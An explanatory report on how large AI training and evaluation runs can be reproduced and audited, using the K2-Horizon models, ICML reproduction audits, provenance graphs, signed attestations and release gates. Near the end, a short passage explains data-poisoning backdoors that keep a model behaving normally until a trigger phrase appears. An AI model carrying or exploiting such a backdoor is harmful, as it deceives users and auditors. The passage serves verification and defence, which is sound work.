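# Records for reproducing and auditing large AI training and evaluation runs

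## What does it mean to reproduce or audit an AI run?

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. They are the result of weeks or months of computation over text and other data, and with present methods nobody can work out from the numbers what that computation was. A developer who says that a model learned from certain data, or scored 70% on a certain test, is describing events that outsiders did not see. People can check such claims by reproducing the work, which means repeating some or all of it and comparing the results, or by auditing it, which means examining the evidence it left behind. In both cases they are checking a run, which is one execution of a training or evaluation job, from fixed inputs to a saved result.

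### A training run, stage by stage

Language models are trained in phases, each starting from the parameters the previous one produced. The first phase, *pre-training*, uses a huge and varied body of text, and the last, *post-training*, uses much smaller, targeted data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) adds a *mid-training* phase between them but notes that the term has no standard definition.

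One example is K2-Horizon, a family of six models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes the whole process in unusual detail. The largest model has 375 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word).

The team first collected web crawls, scientific papers, code, patents and other data, removed duplicates, and scored 7.75 billion web documents with three automatic quality classifiers. Each document's highest score determined its quality tier. About 10 trillion tokens of the pre-training data are synthetic, meaning that other AI models wrote them, such as worked mathematics solutions and programming tasks with answers. The team then shuffled its web data using fixed seeds (starting values for the random-number generator), so the same input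 and configuration produce the same order.

In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and a program called the optimizer adjusts the parameters after each batch of text. Training the largest K2-Horizon model took 450,000 of these adjustments, called steps, with about 33.6 million tokens in each batch. After step 210,000, the team changed the mixture of data and discarded the optimizer's state, the running statistics that set the size of each adjustment. The system saved a checkpoint, a copy from which training can resume, about every 250 steps. It later deleted most of the old checkpoints, usually keeping one per 5,000 steps.

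The loss (the measure of prediction error) sometimes jumped during the run, and the standard response was to restart from the latest checkpoint. In 40 cases the run went back further, once by 4,217 steps. Around step 200,520 it resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times, and got past the problem only after returning to step 200,000. These restarts left branches of training that the finished model does not descend from, and 69% of the loss spikes in the first part of pre-training happened on them.

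The team then mid-trained the model on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, including long documents. Next, the team trained five copies of the model separately with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and an update makes successful behavior more likely. Each copy specialized in a different area, such as search or tool use. Finally, the team merged the five copies into one model, which took a few minutes, and fine-tuned it on 330 billion tokens of demonstrations.

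Several groups did this work. The K2 Team lists its contributors by workstream, and only one person appears under both pre-training data and pre-training infrastructure. The team also says that one advantage of the five-copies approach is that different teams can train the copies on different clusters with different settings. Whenever one group hands a file to another, the details of that file matter. For instance, mid-training of the largest model began from an average of four late checkpoints, so a successor who started from only the last one would be training a different model.

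An evaluation run is shorter than a training run but has as many parts. It uses a checkpoint and an evaluation harness, the software that presents tasks to the model, gives it tools and a budget, and scores its answers. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a live computer terminal, the two mid-sized small models got three attempts per task, up to 250 turns and a two-hour limit. On another test, a different company's model judged some of the answers. Faults in this setup can look like faults in the model. When the team fixed a bug in how tool descriptions reached the model, accuracy in one evaluation run rose from 74.65% to 76.98%.

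### Repeating, rebuilding, confirming, auditing

Authors use the same reproducibility terms for different concepts, as *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (2023) observes. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) collects competing definitions, including Drummond's: "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them." The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have checked, now uses the words in nearly the reverse sense. ACM swapped its two definitions in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*), so a "replicated" badge from April 2020 means something different from one from June 2020. It is safer to ask what someone did than to rely on these terms, and there are four common answers.

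They may have repeated the run on the same machines. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* calls this repeatability, meaning that researchers can reliably redo their own computation. K2-Horizon includes an unplanned example. Near step 199,500, the team resumed training from the same checkpoint ten times. Six of the attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those six hit a loss spike there or within the next four steps. The results were close but not identical. Repetition alone also proves little, since a mistake in the data or the code would repeat just as reliably.

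Rebuilding, which ACM now calls reproducing, is harder. A different group takes the developer's data, code and settings and tries to get the same result somewhere else. An outside laboratory might download the K2-Horizon code and data, train the smallest model on its own cluster, and check whether the model's test scores are close to the published ones. If they are not, one likely cause is something the first team did but did not record.

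Another group may test the finding without using the original files. ACM calls this replication and asks for artifacts developed "completely independently". The National Academies definition emphasizes collecting new data, according to *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023). For example, Bergsma and colleagues (2026) found that the loss curves of models of different sizes nearly coincide, after rescaling, when the training settings grow together with the training budget. The K2 Team later saw the same pattern in four of its own models, which it trained with its own software. The two groups were not fully independent, because Joel Hestness co-wrote the earlier paper and also contributed to K2-Horizon. A confirmation like this supports the general finding but doesn't show whether the first group's runs went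 as that group described them.

Auditing addresses that last question directly, without rebuilding anything. If a company states that it ran its safety tests on the same model that it sells, an auditor with access to both files can compare them in minutes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep, secure access to non-public information. Most third-party assessments today do not meet that definition, because they rely on public information and public products. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists four ways to check a developer: human-led audits, software audit trails that are hard to falsify, hardware that provides evidence of what it did, and legal protection for employees who speak up.

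### The claims people want checked

Most disputed claims fall into five categories. The examples below come from K2-Horizon's largest model. The right-hand column describes general ways such claims can go wrong and isn't meant to suggest that this team made these mistakes.

| Claim | Example | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Which data went in | 15.1 trillion tokens, in two phases with different mixtures | The developer omits a source from the list, or the data contain the test questions |
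| How much computing the run used | 450,000 pre-training steps | Discarded branches, trial runs or a second secret run drop out of the count |
| Which code and settings ran | One learning rate at its peak through each pre-training phase, after a warm-up | Somebody changed a setting midway and left no note |
| Which model took the test | The released version | The company tests one file and serves another |
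| What it scored | 70.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | The tester allowed more time or more attempts than the comparison models got |

Even an honest developer can find it hard to give a single answer to these questions. The cluster executed more than 450,000 steps for this model because each rollback discarded hundreds or thousands of them, so the developer could defensibly report compute with or without the discarded steps. It can also be unclear which model was tested. The K2 Team notes that the scores of its 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models on two benchmarks come from later checkpoints, saved after extra training to reduce repetitive loops. Without that note, a reader could test the wrong checkpoint and accuse the team of inflating its results.

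### Digests, commitments and signatures

A record can identify a file exactly by including its digest, a short fingerprint that a cryptographic hash function computes from the file's contents. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 64-character digest for a file of any size. The digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the digest of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Changing one bit of a file hundreds of gigabytes long also produces a very different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 digest.

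*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of openly available language models, loaded each model at its default version from a public repository and recorded the snapshot's hash. The default version can later change, but the hash still identifies the version the study used.

A digest can also show that a file hasn't changed without revealing its contents in advance. Suppose a developer writes 500 private test questions in March, sends a regulator only the file's digest, and hands over the file itself in September. The regulator then recomputes the digest, and if it matches, the questions are exactly the ones from March. A digest handed over in advance like this is called a commitment. If the secret is short, such as a score in whole percent, the regulator could discover it early by computing the digests of all 101 possible scores. To prevent this, the developer attaches a long random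 number to the score before computing the digest, and reveals both later.

A digital signature shows who sent the digest. The developer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature on the March digest. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and only the holder of the private key could have made it, so the developer cannot disown the digest in September.

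These checks link people to the files they signed, but they don't show that a training run used or produced those files. A developer can sign the digest of one dataset and train on another, and every check above will still pass. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes how to close this gap: a trusted system has to record each training step's inputs and outputs as the step happens. The result would be an attestation, a signed statement that a particular process produced a particular file.

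### Why nobody just runs it again

A frontier model can't be checked by simply training it again with the stated data and code and comparing the two models. There are several reasons for this, of which cost is the most familiar.

A verifier who had to repeat each training run would need a budget like the developer's. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, which means roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations to pre-train the largest K2-Horizon model. A thousand of the Nvidia H200 chips that the team used, running at 40% of their rated speed, would need about two months. This rough estimate leaves out every later stage and every discarded branch. The computing used in frontier training has also doubled about every six months for a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

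Most verifiers lack the materials they would need to start reproducing a run. The K2 Team remarks that even developers who publish their weights rarely release the data, intermediate states and decisions behind them. Verifiers may also have different hardware. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) documents a fully open model built on AMD chips, and a laboratory with only Nvidia machines could not repeat that run, though it could follow the same procedure.

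Even a verifier with the money, the ingredients and the right chips could learn only a limited amount from retraining, because the same code and data can produce different weights on different runs, largely through tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic. Aguirre and Millet conclude that retraining cannot validate a document about a model's origins. This seems right for a comparison of exact weights, since the weights could differ even if the developer was honest. Similar scores from a rebuilt model are some evidence, but many different training histories could lead to similar scores. Checking therefore has to rely on records made during the run, perhaps together with re-execution of short stretches of it.

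### Who is asking

Colleagues are the first to ask about a run, and they do so every day. The software that restarted K2-Horizon after loss spikes deliberately had no guard against resuming repeatedly from the same checkpoint, because repeated failures at one step are a sign that the checkpoint needs attention. An engineer can notice this sign only if the earlier attempts are visible. Researchers elsewhere also want to build on a result, but they often lack the computing power to test it.

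OpenAI and outside co-authors wrote a 2020 report on verifiable claims, and OpenAI's summary of it lists questions that other parties might have. A customer might want to know whether a translation service protects sensitive documents as promised. A regulator might want to trace the steps that led to an accident. A developer might want to know whether its competitors follow good practice or cut corners. Aguirre and Millet point out that customers cannot tell whether the model answering them is the one an auditor approved. Regulators can demand reports, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

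Auditing is hardest between rival states. A colleague can open the logs, and an auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement, but two governments that distrust each other may not accept any third party. Each would also worry about backdoors in the checking equipment, so the board thinks they would have to inspect its hardware and software together. One side may also want to confirm facts that the other regards as military secrets, such as how much computing the other has and where it is located.

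## How often can outsiders reproduce published AI results?

Estimates of how much published AI research outsiders can reproduce range from under 10% to over 60%, mostly because researchers count different things. Some run the code and compare its output with the paper's results, while others only check whether the paper links to any code. A claim can also fail before anyone runs code if the paper is too vague to check.

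### Claims in developers' own documents

*From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury's audit from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested whether a reader could validate model developers' claims using only the information published alongside each claim. Chaudhury scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers on a custom six-field rubric and found 21% of the claims (about 13) directly verifiable.

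The main causes of failure were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test procedure, and no access to what a reader would need to repeat the evaluation. For example, the claim that a model "refuses most dangerous requests" gives readers no specific figure to check. If the developer reports 92% instead but leaves out how many times it tried each request, readers can't reproduce the number. And if the requests are secret, readers can't repeat the evaluation even with a perfect description of the procedure.

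The audit is a small proof of concept, with about five claims per developer, and a different rubric could give a noticeably different percentage. It also measured whether people can check the claims, not whether the claims are true. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* used a larger sample: 412 claims from 68 model cards (the descriptions that developers publish with their models) and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmark project. On a three-point scale, 38.1% of all the claims had good support, compared with only 26.3% of the safety claims.

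### Nineteen days of re-running papers

Research papers usually describe their methods in more detail than product announcements do, so outsiders can attempt to repeat the work. From July 15 to August 2, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, invited volunteers to reproduce ICML papers with coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, August 2026) reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks covering 2,226 papers and 35,908 extracted claims.

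At least one claim held up in 51% of the papers, but papers usually make several claims, and only 266 papers (12%) held up in full. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was false or in dispute. Independent teams reached conflicting results for 242 papers.

These figures depend on the grading method. Hugging Face's guide for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required a page for each major claim, with the experiment's setup and results, and a downloadable bundle of scripts, logs and outputs. If a paper had no public code, the agent still had to attempt an independent reproduction. An automated judge then gave each claim a verdict. A full reproduction or full falsification earned two points, a "toy" reproduction at reduced scale earned one, and anything else earned zero (Hugging Face, 2026).

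According to a participant's tally in a Hugging Face discussion, one language model, GLM-5.2, judged every logbook. Hugging Face (2026) promised a human review of the prize winners, so most verdicts probably rest on that model alone. A "full" reproduction could also use a similar open model in place of the paper's underlying model, if that model wasn't the paper's own contribution. The guide did not treat this substitution as a toy test.

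The same participant found 405 claims, across 240 papers, that the judge had marked verified in one logbook and falsified in another. One was a mathematical corollary about a quantity α. One agent tested the endpoint of the corollary's range, α = 2/3, at 60 network widths and found that the corollary was wrong there. Another agent tested only four smaller values, at three widths, so its results could all be correct even if the corollary is false.

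### What a reduced test can refute

A small experiment can refute a universal statement. If a theorem says that a method converges for every starting point, one starting point where it doesn't converge disproves it, and a laptop may be enough to find one. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness among the event's confirmed errors. Scale also matters little when the fault is visible in the code. In one paper, the loss function in the theory differed from the one in the program, and in another, the padding tokens, filler that brings texts to equal length, distorted the evaluation.

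Small experiments provide only weak evidence for or against claims about large models. If a paper reports that a method improves a model with 70 billion parameters, and an agent finds no improvement at 1 billion, both results may be right. Short runs can also miss problems. Some counterexamples in the event appeared only after a brief experiment would have stopped.

Small samples also add noise. The logbook *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* tested a model on ten problems and found that extra attempts solved none that the first attempt had missed. Even if extra attempts would solve another 20% of all problems, a sample of ten would show no gain about 11% of the time. The participant used this test as a stand-in for many papers' claims about reasoning and decoding, and fairly claimed only the points for a toy-scale reproduction.

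Reviewers later overturned some of the event's "falsified" verdicts, but some authors confirmed the errors that participants had found and began correcting them. An automated "falsified" verdict is therefore a good reason to re-examine a paper, but not enough to dismiss it.

SAI, a research-review company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, published a separate audit in July 2026. Its agents examined all 168 papers that ICML chose for oral presentation, about 0.7% of submissions. They downloaded code, models and data where they could, ran the experiments, and compared the results with each paper's claims. They reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers, and more than 80% in only eight.

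Press accounts divide those eight by different totals. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) uses the 105 papers on which SAI completed a reproduction, which gives 7.6%. 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026) uses the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, which gives 8.7%. Both figures are close to the 12% of papers that passed in full at the Hugging Face event, though the selection of papers and the grading differed. An agent's own mistakes can lower these figures, so a failed reproduction doesn't establish that the paper is wrong, let alone fraudulent.

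### An estimate from documentation

The most optimistic figure comes from *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman et al., 2026), which did not re-run any experiments. The study used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. For each empirical paper, the model recorded whether seven items were present: pseudocode, open code, open datasets, the split between training and test data, hardware, software versions, and the experimental setup.

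Documentation improved. The share of papers with at least five of the seven items rose from 8% to 43%, and the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. The model did well on most items when its answers were checked against 160 papers labeled by hand. Reproducibility checklists, which the conferences began to introduce in 2019, don't seem to have driven the change. Of 35 trends (seven items at five conferences), 15 became steeper after the conference introduced a checklist or similar guideline, no more than would be expected by chance. Hardware descriptions were the exception and improved faster afterward at every conference.

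The step from documentation to reproducibility is much less secure. The authors took success rates from an earlier study by Gundersen and colleagues, who had reproduced 5 of 15 papers with open data alone (33%) and 6 of 7 papers with open code as well (86%). They applied these rates to each year's papers and counted nothing for papers with private data:

estimated rate = 0.33 × (share with open data only) + 0.86 × (share with open code and data)

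For 2024 this gives 0.33 × 27% + 0.86 × 64%, or about 64%, and the same calculation for 2014 gives 28%. Both estimates rest on 22 reproduction attempts. If one more of the seven papers with code had failed, the 2024 estimate would drop to about 55%. The formula also assumes that the same rates held at every conference for eleven years. Coakley and colleagues call the result "highly uncertain" and say that they inferred it rather than tested it.

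Direct tests by people have also produced a wide range of results. The same paper reports that Collberg and Proebsting could run the code of only 48.3% of 601 computer science papers, while Raff reproduced 63.4% of 255 papers by writing the algorithms from scratch.

There are two likely reasons why 64% is so far above SAI's 8%. First, Gundersen and colleagues tested whether they could draw the same conclusions as the original authors, and a paper's main conclusion can hold even if many of its individual numbers can't be reproduced. Second, the code a paper links to may be incomplete. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent inspect 100 randomly chosen empirical papers from NeurIPS, another leading conference. Of these, 87 had retrievable code, but the agent found the code that produced every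 result it traced for only eight papers. It could have overlooked some code. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of the discrepancies it reported and judged just 1.7% of them incorrect, but their review didn't measure how often the agent missed code.

### Where reproductions get stuck

*ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on complaints from people who had tried to run published code. Many researchers put their code on GitHub, a hosting site where users can open a public "issue" when something doesn't work. The group collected issues on papers from NeurIPS 2022 and 2024 and from ICLR 2026, another large conference, and used a language model to select those about reproduction. This left 7,553 issues on 1,149 papers.

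The group sorted the issues into four types:

| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Immediate crash | The program fails at startup, for instance because a module is missing |
| Late crash | The program fails during training or evaluation |
| Silent wrong setup | The code or files don't match the experiment in the paper, for instance because the checkpoint is a different one |
| Silent wrong number | The program finishes, but its results disagree with the paper |

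Setups that were wrong but raised no error made up 52–59% of the reported issues at each conference. The true share may be higher, because users who didn't notice the problem couldn't report it.

Li and colleagues then gave AI agents the papers and code, hid the users' issues from them, and asked them to predict what would go wrong without running anything. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, found a problem related to at least one user's report for 89.7% of the ICLR papers, at about $1.26 per paper. It identified the exact problem for 59.7%. Agents did worst on late crashes and wrong numbers, which often become apparent only when someone runs the code. Another language model judged the matches, and a human annotator agreed with it on 128 of 150 sample pairs.

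These findings don't give a failure rate, because the group selected papers that already had at least one relevant issue. A repository with no reported issues may just have no users. When the researchers had an agent inspect three such repositories, it raised 18 concerns, and manual inspection supported 14 of them.

### The records that are missing, and frontier models

In many of these failures, nobody can trace a published number to the exact procedure that produced it. In one SAI case that 程 describes, a paper reported that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the figure for the published checkpoint was 6.31%. Another paper had a table of scores from an AI judge, but its repository contained neither the judge nor any script that could have generated the table.

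Gaps in the software environment are also frequent. Li and colleagues manually examined 89 cases in which an agent's top prediction didn't match the one issue users had reported. Each prediction still had concrete support in the repository. The predictions included 27 mismatches between documentation and code, 23 dependency or environment gaps, and 23 cases of missing or poorly specified files. A complete record would have tied each result to its code, settings, software versions, data and checkpoint.

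Even careful records aren't enough to reproduce a result if the model is no longer available. Four papers in SAI's audit relied on such models, so nobody can now repeat those experiments. Likewise, nobody can reproduce a commercial model's scores once its developer withdraws the model.

The percentages in these studies probably don't carry over to frontier models, because most of them are for papers whose authors published code, and frontier developers usually keep theirs private. Even ordinary papers can be expensive to reproduce in full. 机器之心 puts the median cost for one of the ICML papers at about $8,900, with 17 papers above $100,000. Agents at the Hugging Face event could often swap in a similar model, but a claim about a particular frontier model has to be tested on that model.

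The kinds of failure are more likely to apply to large companies, which can also test the wrong checkpoint or leave out a setting. It is hard to judge from frontier developers' papers whether they make such mistakes less often. Coakley and colleagues found no systematic difference in documentation between papers with industry authors and purely academic ones, but they suggest that companies may now publish mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive advantage.

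## What has to be written down, and how?

Many reproductions fail because the original team never wrote down a detail it knew. A complete training record lets another engineer set up the same run and an auditor find out what happened at any step.

### The contents of a training record

| Item | What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data versions and filtering | Digests of the raw and filtered files, plus each filter, its threshold and its place in the sequence | Nobody can rebuild the dataset or say which documents the model saw |
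| Order of batches | The passages in each batch, or the seed and program that produce the order | A rebuilt run uses the same text in a different order and ends with different parameters |
| Code | The exact version, plus any unsaved local edits | The published code may differ from the code that ran |
| Dependencies and container image | The version and digest of every library, and the digest of the image | The program crashes, or runs with a library that behaves differently |
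| Settings | Every value the program used, including defaults | A new library version changes a default and nobody notices |
| Random seeds | The seed of each process, and the generator's state at each checkpoint | The model starts from different parameters, or draws different random numbers after a restart |
| Chips and drivers | Chip model, driver version and network between the chips | Small numerical differences have no explanation |
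| Parallel layout | How the run divided the model and the batches among the chips | The arithmetic happens in a different order, and saved pieces may not fit together |
| Restarts and manual interventions | The step, the checkpoint, what changed and why | The record describes a smoother run than the real one |
| Digests of outputs | One for every checkpoint, log and final model | A tester can't show which checkpoint took the test |
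| Approvals | Who proposed each change, who approved it and when | An auditor can't tell an authorized change from an unauthorized one |

A dataset's name rarely identifies its contents, because teams often filter the same data again and keep the name. Suppose a filter keeps web pages that a quality classifier scores above 0.50. Raising the threshold to 0.52 could remove millions of pages, and a reader who has only the name wouldn't know. The record needs digests of both the dataset and the classifier, since the classifier is a model with its own versions. The team also has to store the text itself, because web pages change or disappear, and a digest can reveal a change but can't recover the old text.

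The order of batches matters because each training step starts from the parameters left by the previous step. Recording the order takes little storage. In the largest K2-Horizon run, each batch was equivalent in size to about 4,096 passages of 8,192 tokens each. With passages of that length, storing an eight-byte identifier for every passage in all 450,000 steps would take about 15 GB.

For code, engineers usually record a commit, a snapshot that the version-control program Git identifies by a hash. A commit doesn't include edits made on the cluster but never committed, so the record needs those as well. It also needs exact library versions, because if a program requests "numpy" without a version number, the installer picks whatever version is current that day. A lock file prevents this by listing exact versions, and a container image packages the libraries together with the operating-system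 files around them. Containers normally use the graphics driver of the machine they run on, so engineers need to record the driver version separately.

Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, points out that the random numbers a run draws depend on how the cluster schedules its processes as well as on the seed. This is one reason to record the parallel layout. If a team doubles the number of chips but keeps the same seed, each process may read different passages and draw different random numbers.

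Restarts and interventions are easy to leave out of the record because they often happen at night and under pressure. In the largest K2-Horizon run, the team discarded the optimizer's state after step 210,000, so someone who repeated the run without knowing this would get a different model from that point on. Approvals matter more for auditing a run than for rebuilding it. If a filter for dangerous biology papers was off for two weeks, the settings log can show that, but only an approval record can show whether a manager agreed or one engineer acted alone.

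Recent proposals for these records each leave something out. *Workflow Cards* (2026) defines a standard summary of a single run. Its required fields include the start and end times, hardware, code repository and main software versions, and it has a free-text field for anomalies and decisions made mid-run. The commit, random seeds and full list of libraries are optional. The paper's example card, for a climate forecast, gives the commit as "private" and lists five libraries without version numbers, so an outsider couldn't repeat the run from the card. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, want commits, lock files and the digest of the container image, but their list omits the parallel layout and restarts. Hatta's list has the most detail on hardware and data. None of the three includes who approved a change.

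Even an imperfect run record adds information that other documents lack. *Workflow Cards* had a language model answer 33 questions about five fine-tuning projects from Hugging Face, and two other models scored the answers from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.611 with all the documents available and 0.265 without the run record, while removing the dataset description made little difference. However, 13 of the questions were about the run itself, and a language model had invented the run details for this test. The result therefore shows that existing model and dataset descriptions leave out the run, but it doesn't show how accurate real run records would be.

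### A graph of what came from what

Many tools use PROV to record how files relate to each other, which a list of files doesn't show. PROV is a data model that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, published as *PROV-DM* (2013). It has three kinds of node. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset or a checkpoint. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent, as Dublin Core defines it, is responsible for an activity or for an entity's existence, so it can be a person, a company or a program.

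Suppose an insurer fine-tunes an open model on its old letters to customers, and an engineer named Dana does the work. The graph would contain these links:

| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
| letters-v5 | wasGeneratedBy | filtering-5 |
| filtering-5 | used | raw-letters |
| tuning-17 | used | letters-v5 |
| tuning-17 | used | base-model |
| tuning-17 | used | settings-17 |
| claims-model-2 | wasGeneratedBy | tuning-17 |
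| claims-model-2 | wasDerivedFrom | base-model |
| tuning-17 | wasAssociatedWith | Dana |
| Dana | actedOnBehalfOf | the insurer |

Most links run from a later thing to an earlier one, so a reader can start at the finished model and trace it back to its sources. A reader can also follow the links forward. If Dana discovers that the raw letters contained medical records, she can search for every activity that used them, then for everything those activities produced, and arrive at claims-model-2.

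The same graph can record interruptions and changes made partway through a run. If the training crashed halfway and Dana lowered the learning rate before resuming, she would record two tuning activities with a checkpoint between them, and the second would use a different settings file. An approval can also be an activity, with Dana's manager as its agent.

PROV is a vocabulary, though, and it doesn't require anyone to record enough. A graph with one model, one activity and no data is valid PROV, so two companies could both follow the standard and leave an auditor with very different amounts of evidence.

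### Capturing the graph while the run happens

Drawing such a graph by hand would be impractical for a run with thousands of checkpoints. *yProv4ML* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) describes a free software library that builds one during training. The engineer adds a line at the start of the training program, another at the end, and calls in between to record fixed values such as the learning rate, changing values such as the loss, and files such as checkpoints. The library automatically collects some other information, including environment variables and the program's required libraries. Each process writes its own file in PROV-JSON, a text format for PROV graphs, and another file can link these files.

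The quality of the graph depends on those calls. If the engineer forgets to log a dataset, the graph omits it. The library also treats anything it logs as an output unless the engineer marks it as an input (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025, *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*). A training set logged without that mark could look like a product of the run.

yProv4ML covers the training task itself. For the steps around it, Padovani, Anantharaj and colleagues, in *A software ecosystem for multi-level provenance management in large-scale scientific workflows*, describe a companion library that records a whole pipeline as a series of tasks. A reader can start with the pipeline and then open the detailed record of one training task. This suits projects in which one group prepares the data and another trains the model.

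The developers measured yProv4ML's overhead on a very small job, training a network to recognize handwritten digits. They ran it without tracking, with the default tracking, and with additional measurements of the whole system. Training took longest with the additional measurements, while memory use differed little in a test of 15 passes over the data. The paper plots the times without stating a percentage and lists lower overhead as future work. The relative overhead may well be smaller in a large run, where a single step takes seconds, but a test on a digit classifier can't show whether it is.

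Researchers have also used yProv4ML on larger jobs, with up to 512 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. In a separate study there, they trained models with 100 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 8 to 128 GPUs. They were studying which models made the best use of energy, so they didn't compare runs with and without the library. These jobs show that yProv4ML can run at that scale, but they don't establish how much it slows training.

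File size was easier to control. One record took 39.82 MB as plain text, but less than 3 MB in total after the developers moved the long series of measurements into formats designed for numbers. An engineer still can't re-run an experiment from the PROV file alone, although the developers want to make that possible.

*Workflow Provenance in the Lifecycle of Scientific Machine Learning* (2020) tested how well an earlier tracking system scaled, using seismic data on one, two, four and eight machines with six GPUs each. Each added machine brought its own training job and data, so the run time should have stayed level if tracking caused no delay. The team concluded that the system scaled well up to 48 GPUs. However, these were separate jobs running side by side, and training a single model across thousands of chips could give different results.

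How much record-keeping slows a run depends heavily on the level of detail. *ProvQML* (2026) records how individual training examples feed into the model's parameters at each iteration. On its full dataset, with 57 features per example, the computation took 272.8 seconds, compared with 54 seconds in a system that records no provenance. A fivefold slowdown would be impractical for a training run that already takes months, so large runs will have to record only files, batches and steps.

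Engineers can also record a run without changing their code by using system-level collectors, which log a program's activity from outside. Katz and Marinov note that these collectors slow programs down, and that published measurements of the slowdown use incompatible benchmarks.

### From a claim to a release check

A PROV file is ordinary text that anyone with access can edit, so a record is useful to people outside the team only if someone ties it to a particular model and signs it. Tan and colleagues work out how a company could do this for language models and then check the result automatically.

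The scheme uses in-toto, an open format for attestations. Each attestation has a *subject*, which identifies a file by its digest, and a *predicate*, which holds the claims about that file. For a training run, the claims cover the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware, and the run's times and logs. The attestation contains the model's digest, so attaching it to another model would create a detectable mismatch.

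The developer then signs the attestation with Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore can check the signer's identity through an existing account and issue a certificate that expires within minutes, so the developer doesn't have to guard a private key for years, as with ordinary signatures. Sigstore also records each signature in a public log, where the developer can find any that an impostor made in its name.

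A second set of claims describes how to use the model safely. They cover its file format, whether it comes with extra code, the results of malware scans and the permissions it needs. Format matters because some older model files can run a program on the user's computer as soon as it loads them.

A program that Tan and colleagues call a promotion gate runs this check, and every model has to pass it before entering a company's training or production systems. The gate first examines the file format and applies rules for safe loading. Then it verifies any signatures and attestations, scans the files for malicious code, and collects warnings from any other security tools the company has. It allows, blocks or quarantines the model and logs the reasons.

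In the paper's example, a team downloads a model from a public site. The model has no signature, and its format allows code to run during loading. The gate quarantines it and reports what would fix the problem, such as a safer format or a signature from a known source. If the company then loads the model in an isolated test environment and sees it contact an unknown server, the gate blocks the model.

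Tan and colleagues have proposed this design but haven't yet measured how well it works. They plan to simulate attacks and count the steps that trigger at least one rule. They also plan to count false alarms on harmless models, which will be just as important because a gate that quarantined every model would score perfectly on the first measure.

Tan and colleagues would record the settings, seeds and hardware details as hashes, which would also make a run harder to repeat. A verifier can use a hash to confirm a value they already have, but not to fill in a missing one. Hashing may not keep a common seed such as 42 secret either.

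### What a signature can't show

A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. If Dana believes she trained on version 5 of the letters but her settings file pointed to version 4, she will sign a false attestation in good faith. A dishonest developer can sign one knowingly.

Companies can make records harder to falsify by having an automated system produce them instead of individuals. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets graded requirements for this. The first build level requires a record of how the software was built. The second requires a hosted build service to create and sign that record. The third requires the service to isolate each build, so that the people who control the build can't reach the signing key. At that level, a developer would have to compromise the build service to forge a record.

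SLSA fits ordinary software better than AI. A software build usually takes minutes and needs no human help, while a large training run can last months, with engineers restarting it and changing its settings. Tan and colleagues also note that SLSA and Sigstore largely leave out where training data came from and how a model changes over time.

An accurate record can still describe a dangerous model. Someone may have planted a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase. If the poisoned examples that create the backdoor were already in the dataset, the developer can honestly sign the dataset's digest, the code and the finished model. Tan and colleagues accept that neither integrity checks nor scans can rule this out.

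### Signing whole models and listing their ingredients

A large model is usually stored as a folder of files. Its parameters may fill dozens of them, and others hold the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. To sign the model as a whole, a developer can list the digest of every file and sign that list. A user who checks only the parameter files could miss an altered tokenizer, but checking every file against the signed list would reveal it.

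A bill of materials lists what a product contains. Software companies use these lists to find which of their products include a library with a newly discovered flaw. An AI bill of materials also lists datasets, models and training processes. Tan and colleagues would write theirs in CycloneDX, a format that supports machine-learning components, and include it with each release.

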